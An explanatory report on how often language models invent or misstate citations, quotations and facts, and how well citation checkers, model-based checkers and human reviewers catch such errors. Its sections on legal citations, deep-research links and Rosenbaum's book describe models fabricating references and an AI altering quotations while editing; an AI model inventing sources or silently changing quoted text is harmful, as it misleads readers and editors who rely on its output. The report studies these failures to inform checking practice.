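|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The model typically gave the correct first author and invented the rest. An editor who searches for the title will find the paper and may look no further. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the same point about errors in general and adds that people may stop checking facts once models are right often enough. Topaz and colleagues did not assess whether the real papers supported the sentences, so even the 54.6 per cent may include references that a specialist would reject.

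### Legal citations

A newer model can be worse at legal citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that were each the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented cases. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. Their description of the experiment doesn't mention web search.

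Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 per cent of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from August 2024, invented 1.23 per cent, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 per cent. That increase is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001). These figures are minimums because the researchers counted only citations to cases that did not exist and citations that gave the name of a different case. They marked a real case as correct even if it didn't support the argument.

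Newer models cite more obscure cases, which are harder to recall, but this can't fully explain why GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate than GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which other decisions had cited a median of over 500 times. GPT-4o cited the least famous cases, with a median as low as 105, yet had the lowest error rate. The study doesn't identify another explanation, and it covers only one company's free models, the newest of which is now a year old.

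Newer models also put more citations in each document. The average was about 11, assuming each prompt produced one document. If errors were independent, about 13 per cent of documents that length would contain at least one invented case at an error rate of 1.23 per cent per citation, and 53 per cent would at a rate of 6.57 per cent. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. Still, if a model halves its error rate per citation but doubles its number of citations, the draft contains as many false citations as before, and the person checking it has twice as many to look up.

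### What web search changes

Search should help with references because it lets a model copy details from a page instead of recalling them. The clearest comparison comes from HalluHard, a test of conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without search and about 30 per cent with it, the lowest rate of any configuration tested. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2 per cent with search. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so the halving is more informative than the rates.

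Models can invent sources even when search is on. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems with search, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent of each system's links were invented. They counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed.

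Two of the ten were deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight ordinary models with search. This doesn't establish that deep research is less reliable in general, because one agent accounts for nearly all of the difference:

| | Links per report | Invented | Invented links in an average report |
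|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 13.3% | 15 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | 1.4 |

OpenAI's agent was more accurate per link than most of the ordinary models. But each of its reports has so many links that, if errors were independent, about three-quarters of the reports would contain at least one invented link.

A model with search available may still give a link that didn't come from a search result. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's ordinary models was invented, and Rao and colleagues think these models may have composed some addresses themselves. Many of the other systems' dead links were to pages that had once existed, as one would expect from a slightly outdated search index.

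The share of dead links varied by subject too. In a second test, also with search, 4.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in healthcare. These figures include pages that had gone offline, so they overstate how many links the model invented, and they don't measure whether the pages that opened supported the claims attached to them.

### News answers and summaries

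A model that has the right document may still report it inaccurately. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested this for news in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from the ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, with web search available. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as crediting a claim to an outlet that hadn't made it, affected 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies affected 20 per cent.

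These percentages count faulty answers, not faulty statements, so they are higher than the rates for single citations. They are closer to what a publisher needs to know, but the assistants tested were the mid-2025 versions, and later ones may do much better.

Evidence on whether summaries are improving is thinner. Birchtree's *Newer LLMs are getting worse at some things* describes a 2025 study in which newer chatbots made more errors than older ones when summarising research. The typical error was to state a finding more broadly than the original paper did. Checking that the reference exists would not catch this, since the paper is real and the summary is about the right subject. The study's models all predate GPT-5, so it can't show whether summaries have become more or less accurate since.

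Reasoning models may have interrupted the improvement for a time. *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*, a September 2025 *Nature* news story excerpted on the website Information for Practice, reports that these models tended to hallucinate more than their predecessors, but that GPT-5 went against this trend. Together with the legal results, this suggests a long-term fall in hallucination, with reversals.

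These measurements all cover what models add or get wrong. Separate measurements of omissions show that models have become much better at including required words and requested objects, but they still fail often when a request combines many conditions.

### More fake references in print

Fake references in published papers have become more common while the best models have improved. Fortune describes an audit that Topaz's team published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold in three years:

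| Year of publication | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Conference papers on language technology show a similar rise in hallucinated citations. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a count of nearly 300 papers from 2024 and 2025 that contain at least one. Almost all were from 2025, and half were from one conference, EMNLP 2025.

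As with the court cases, wider use of models can raise these counts even while error rates fall. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of being written with a language model's help. Tay attributes almost all the fabrications to general chatbots that compose references from memory, so some authors may not be using the tools that would help them. The counts also lag behind the models, because a paper published in January 2026 may contain references that a model produced in early 2025.

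Studies of the models have a similar delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models. In those from 2026, the median model was 531 days old, up from 246 days in 2023, and 69 per cent tested a model at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 paper that found doctoral students better than generative AI at certain exam questions, but had tested only GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

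Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they retested had faded considerably or disappeared within 15 months of publication. Published error rates therefore usually overstate the failures of the best current models. But a publisher can't assume that its model makes fewer errors than the published figures, since it may be using a small model or one that got worse at the task.

The alternative is to measure the fault rate directly, by having people read a sample of drafts from the model that the publisher actually uses. If they read *n* drafts and find no faults, the true fault rate *q* could still be as high as the value that solves:

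$$
(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

Reading 100 drafts without finding a fault shows only that the fault rate is below about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the earlier example, reading the library's notices stopped being worthwhile when fewer than 0.31 per cent were faulty. To show that its model met that standard, the library would have to read about 970 notices without finding a fault, and it would need a new sample each time the supplier replaced the model.

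## How much automatic checks and human reviewers catch

A publisher that can't accept its model's error rate has to catch the errors before publication. A check helps more if it catches a larger share of errors, and if it catches the kinds that the model tends to make.

Suppose a draft makes 20 factual claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If a check then catches 90 per cent of errors, the chance that one remains falls to about 2 per cent. For *n* claims with an error rate *e*, and a check that catches a share *d* of errors, the chance is:

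$$
1-\bigl(1-e(1-d)\bigr)^{n}
$$

A further check of the same quality would reduce the share of drafts with an error to 0.2 per cent, but only if the two checks miss different errors. Suppose a checker always catches nine kinds of error in ten, all equally common, and never catches the tenth. Running it twice would catch no more than running it once. The result is worse if the writer tends to make errors the checker misses. A checker that catches 90 per cent of errors in general but only 60 per cent of this writer's would leave an error in nearly 8 per cent of drafts.

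A checker is most likely to miss the writer's errors when the same model does both jobs. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize will probably accept that claim when it checks the draft, because its training is the same. Starting a new session doesn't seem to help much. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model caught 50 per cent of factual errors when it reviewed work in the session that produced it and 48 per cent in a fresh one. It caught 18 per cent of errors of context in the original session and 13 per cent in a fresh one. At a catch rate of 50 per cent, the draft with 20 claims would still have a 9.5 per cent chance of containing an error.

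### Rules that a program can test

Instructions about form are the easiest to check, and a program can check them without a language model. It tests the length of the library's notice by splitting the text at the spaces and counting the pieces. It tests the telephone number by stripping the spaces and punctuation from the last line and comparing the digits with those in the timetable. These tests don't use any learned information about libraries, so the program can't make the same factual mistakes as the writer.

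A rule-based check makes mistakes because of how somebody wrote the rule. A simple search for "fee" also finds "coffee", so it would reject a notice that mentions a coffee morning. A search for the whole word "fee" avoids this but misses "fees" unless the programmer lists that too. The telephone test would also pass a last line that gave the right number but labelled it as the fax number.

### Citation checkers

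To check references, a program extracts the bibliography from the document, splits each entry into authors, title, year and identifiers, and searches for the title in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex. It flags the reference if it finds no match or if the details of the best match differ too much from the entry.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five such tools on three documents with 104 references in total. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 faulty. The faults included wrong authors, wrong identifiers, and works that nobody could find.

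| Tool | Faulty references missed, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 (3%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 2 (6%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 4 (12%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 9 (27%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 (45%) | 20 (28%) |

The tools that caught the most faulty references also flagged about half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged 73 per cent of the faulty references and 75 per cent of the sound ones, so on this test its flags did not help tell them apart. It is designed for papers in the layout of one group of conferences, which may explain the result. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document, so the tools' ranking could easily change.

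Suppose a paper has 50 references, one of them invented. At these rates, RefChecker would almost certainly flag the invented one, along with about 25 real ones. An editor would then have about 26 references to look up instead of 50. But an organisation that rejected every paper with a flagged reference, without looking it up, would reject nearly all papers.

Many false alarms come from the databases. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references in computing-education papers where the listed authors seemed not to match the records of the publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the printed paper but garbled in the publisher's data. Another 188 were acceptable variants of real references. Most of the 225 references with errors in the author list left somebody out, a mistake people were making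 long before language models existed.

### Checking what a source says

An automatic check of whether a real reference supports the sentence that cites it has to interpret both texts, so in practice it uses another language model. The model finds the relevant passage in the source and classifies it as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither.

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models catch errors in legal citations. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had language models, and planted errors in half of them. Some citations led to no case or to a different one. Others had a wrong page number, a slightly altered quotation or a false account of what the court had decided. The team added 300 model-written statements about court rulings. Several models then looked for the errors, most using a program that let them search legal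 databases and the web.

| Checker | Errors caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no searching | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with searching | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with searching | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with searching | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. About three-quarters of Claude Code's flags were correct, but it missed more than a third of the errors. In ordinary drafts, the share of correct flags would probably be lower for every checker because there would be fewer real errors to find. Stronger models released since then may catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

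Detection rates varied widely by type of error. GPT-5 caught 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page numbers. Official page numbers are often available only in paid databases. Limited access also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of them as false. GPT-5 flagged only 25 per cent because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding.

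GPT-5 missed some errors for reasons unrelated to legal knowledge. In 36.7 per cent of the misses that Liu and colleagues analysed, it had used all 30 of its permitted steps, often after repeating a search that had already failed. In another 30.6 per cent, it had stopped early, overlooked part of the excerpt or returned its answer in the wrong form. Allowing more steps would let it catch some of these errors.

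The earlier estimate was that 53 per cent of GPT-5.1's legal documents contain at least one invented case. A checker that caught 84.4 per cent of invented cases would cut that share to about 11 per cent. That would be a great improvement, but lawyers still could not file the documents unread.

Checking is easier when the sources are short and the checker has all of them. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had GPT-5 check 605 sentences against the fictional company documents they described. It flagged all 104 sentences with a planted contradiction or unsupported claim, and wrongly flagged 19 of the 501 sound ones. GPT-5 had also written the material, and planted errors may be more obvious than those a model makes on its own. Still, this kind of check should catch the late fee in the library's notice, since the timetable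 is short and doesn't mention a fee.

A model can do much worse when asked to check a whole table. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from ten documents. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also recognised only one of four random passages as unrelated to the documents, and it invented page numbers for two of the others.

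### Missing caveats and paragraphs that don't belong

Omissions are harder for models to detect than additions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using medical notes based on consultation transcripts. They made 298 faulty notes by removing a fact and 202 by adding or altering something. A model then scored each faulty note and its original separately. A perfect checker would always score the faulty note lower, and one that guessed at random would do so half the time.

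Eight versions of the checker were tested on pairs made up of a sound note and a faulty version of it. The faulty note scored lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when content had been added or altered, and in 50 to 63 per cent when content had been left out, counting ties as half. A publisher has no sound original to compare with. On single notes, the best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with omissions and 6.5 per cent of notes without them. Asking explicitly about missing information, rewording the request and taking eight votes all failed to produce a usable detector.

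The same asymmetry appeared when Fox and colleagues switched to a Gemini model, although that model found somewhat more omissions in single notes. A checker from a different developer therefore won't necessarily have independent misses. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. Models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught 71 to 86 per cent of the wrong entries researchers had added, but restored only 10 to 15 per cent of the right entries researchers had deleted.

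Models may miss omissions because a missing fact leaves no tokens for attention to pick up, an explanation Fox and colleagues take from earlier work. This suggests having the program list the facts in the source and check whether the draft contains each one, rather than asking whether anything is missing. When Fox and colleagues did this in separate steps, they caught 24.6 per cent of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Both methods missed most omissions, especially where another part of the note mentioned the missing fact in passing.

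Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose another way to test for a particular fact. Their program changes the fact in the source, say by replacing the library's telephone number with a different one, and measures how much less probable the finished text becomes:

$$
\Delta=\frac{1}{|y|}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x')\bigr]
$$

Here *y* is the finished text, |*y*| its length in tokens, *x* the original source and *x*′ the altered one. Altering the timetable should make the notice much less probable if the notice contains the number, and Δ should be close to zero if it doesn't. The method requires access to a model's token probabilities, and somebody has to choose which facts to test.

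Choosing which facts to look for is the harder part, since a summary has to leave out most of its source. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a detector that learned from old summaries which facts doctors tend to include, then looked for facts of that kind missing from a model's summary. Two doctors reviewed its findings for 25 hospital admissions. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 medically meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a detector that used a language model throughout. Each check cost between 3 and 13 cents. Most publishers have no archive of comparable summaries from which a program could learn what matters.

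A missing telephone number is easy to detect in the library's notice because the request lists what the notice must include. Checks can more easily miss the omission of a caveat that nobody listed. If a footnote in the timetable says that the library closes on the August bank holiday, a notice that leaves this out could still pass every format test and have a source for every sentence. Checks can also miss off-topic material. If the library had let the model search the web, two accurate paragraphs on the building's history would satisfy both the citation checker and the support checker. Recognising that they don't belong requires judging what the notice is for, and the tests described here give little evidence that programs do this well.

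### What reviewers let through

False references in print show how much ordinary human review misses. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. Some real references don't match any database record because of misprints or gaps in the records, so the team measured the share of unmatched references before language models became common and counted only the later excess as invented. They conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

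The *Lancet* audit by Topaz's team found far fewer fabricated references, 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers published over about three years, according to Badalova and Mayr. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap probably comes from the methods, since Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number and confirmed each suspected fabrication, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess across all references. The true number in biomedicine is therefore very uncertain, though both audits found a steep rise.

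Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. Reviewers, editors and the authors themselves had left in 85.3 per cent of the non-existent references. On arXiv, 78.8 per cent of non-existent references got past the moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing bibliographies. Most affected papers had only a few non-existent references, which are harder to notice than a bibliography full of them.

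Leading conferences do little better. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran a program they built, RefChecker, on accepted papers from four machine learning and computer security conferences. They ignored small errors such as a wrong year, and had the program search the web again for any reference it couldn't find. In 2025, about one paper in twenty at two of the conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably invented. Some award-winning papers had them too. Scanning a paper cost about four cents. At SIGCSE's Technical Symposium, a computing-education conference, Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

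Reviewers could catch more than these figures show. Few look up every reference, and a person who did would find most of the invented ones. Badalova and Mayr report that a final check at ACL's 2026 conference found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

Close editing doesn't necessarily include fact-checking. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on truth, came out in May 2026 after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. It still had 26 faulty quotations, including one from the journalist Kara Swisher that she never said. Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that it "fixed" some quotations. Editors caught dead links and false identifiers but missed some of the errors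 that read smoothly.

This account comes from an author defending a book, and it doesn't establish when each quotation went wrong. But if the AI changed quotations after an editor had checked them, even a careful check would have missed those errors. Comparing every quotation with its source after the last change would have caught them.

Review works much better when the reader knows what the text should say. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-drafted medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This 88 per cent reduction is close to the 90 per cent in the opening calculation.

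The difference in catch rates can determine whether reading a draft is worth the cost. In the earlier example, reading the library's notice cost 50 pence. A reader who catches 88 per cent of wrong closing times saves an average of £3.52 per notice. One who catches 15 per cent, as in the biology preprints, saves 60 pence, which barely covers the cost. The librarian should therefore check the notice against the timetable while reading it.

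### Warnings and highlighted passages

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers written by GPT-3.5, some of them deliberately falsified. Readers believed true answers most, subtly false ones less, and wildly false ones least. Half of the readers also saw a warning that answers might be inaccurate, which slightly lowered their belief in the false answers without significantly lowering their belief in the true ones. The participants had no sources to consult. They also saw the warning as part of an experiment, whereas an editor who sees it on every draft may soon stop noticing it.

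Highlighting doubtful passages gives readers more to act on. Kamei and colleagues gave 12 people model-written answers about the fictional company and asked three questions about the facts behind each answer. Readers had up to five minutes per answer and could open the source documents. GPT-5 selected the sentences to highlight.

| What readers saw | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
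| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and written explanations | 86.9% |

Highlighting clearly helped, but the differences among the three highlighted versions could be due to chance. Readers still tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful. They also opened the source documents less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for colours alone. Some readers may have trusted the explanation instead of checking, though the evidence for this is weak.

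Wrong highlights may make readers less accurate. In a further test, the researchers switched the labels on half the answers. Readers got 78.6 per cent of the questions right with switched labels and 90.0 per cent with the original ones. This test always came last and the two halves used different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

Highlighting can also make readers too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Highlighting the facts that supported an answer helped students check it faster, but also made them more likely to believe it. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a tool for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Editors should therefore treat highlights as places to start checking, particularly because current detectors miss so many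 fabrications.

Researchers have not settled whether people notice omissions less than insertions. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is missing instead of correcting what is there. This is plausible, but it is an inference from studies in which serious errors survived review, not a direct comparison of the two kinds of error. The doctors who assessed *OmitEHR* could recognise an important omission once the program had pointed to it. A checklist may help human readers, just as a list of facts helped Fox and colleagues' models.

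### Whether checking uses up the time that drafting saves

The best measurements of review time come from medicine. According to O'Kane and colleagues, software can draft the note for a 15-minute consultation in about a minute, but doctors in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing it, so the software saves time only for doctors who would have needed longer than that to write the note themselves. In a trial of two commercial products, only one reduced the time spent on notes compared with usual practice. Most of the other studies reported savings, but few had a control group, and several also found that notes got longer.

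The evidence is less favourable for replies to patients' messages. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, drew on about 146,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the models' drafts often created more editing work than they saved. The drafts left out follow-up questions that a doctor would have asked and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

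*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts they received. The software gave staff more to review because it drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that went unanswered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts in such trials needed editing and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload had eased. A publisher should therefore time the work instead of asking staff whether the drafts help.

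Checking an article with many references can take longer than drafting it. A model may write an article with 50 references in a few minutes, but an editor who spends two minutes looking up each one needs an hour and 40 minutes, or 52 minutes if RefChecker narrows the list to 26. Looking up the references confirms only that the cited works exist. Reading them to see whether they support the article takes even longer.
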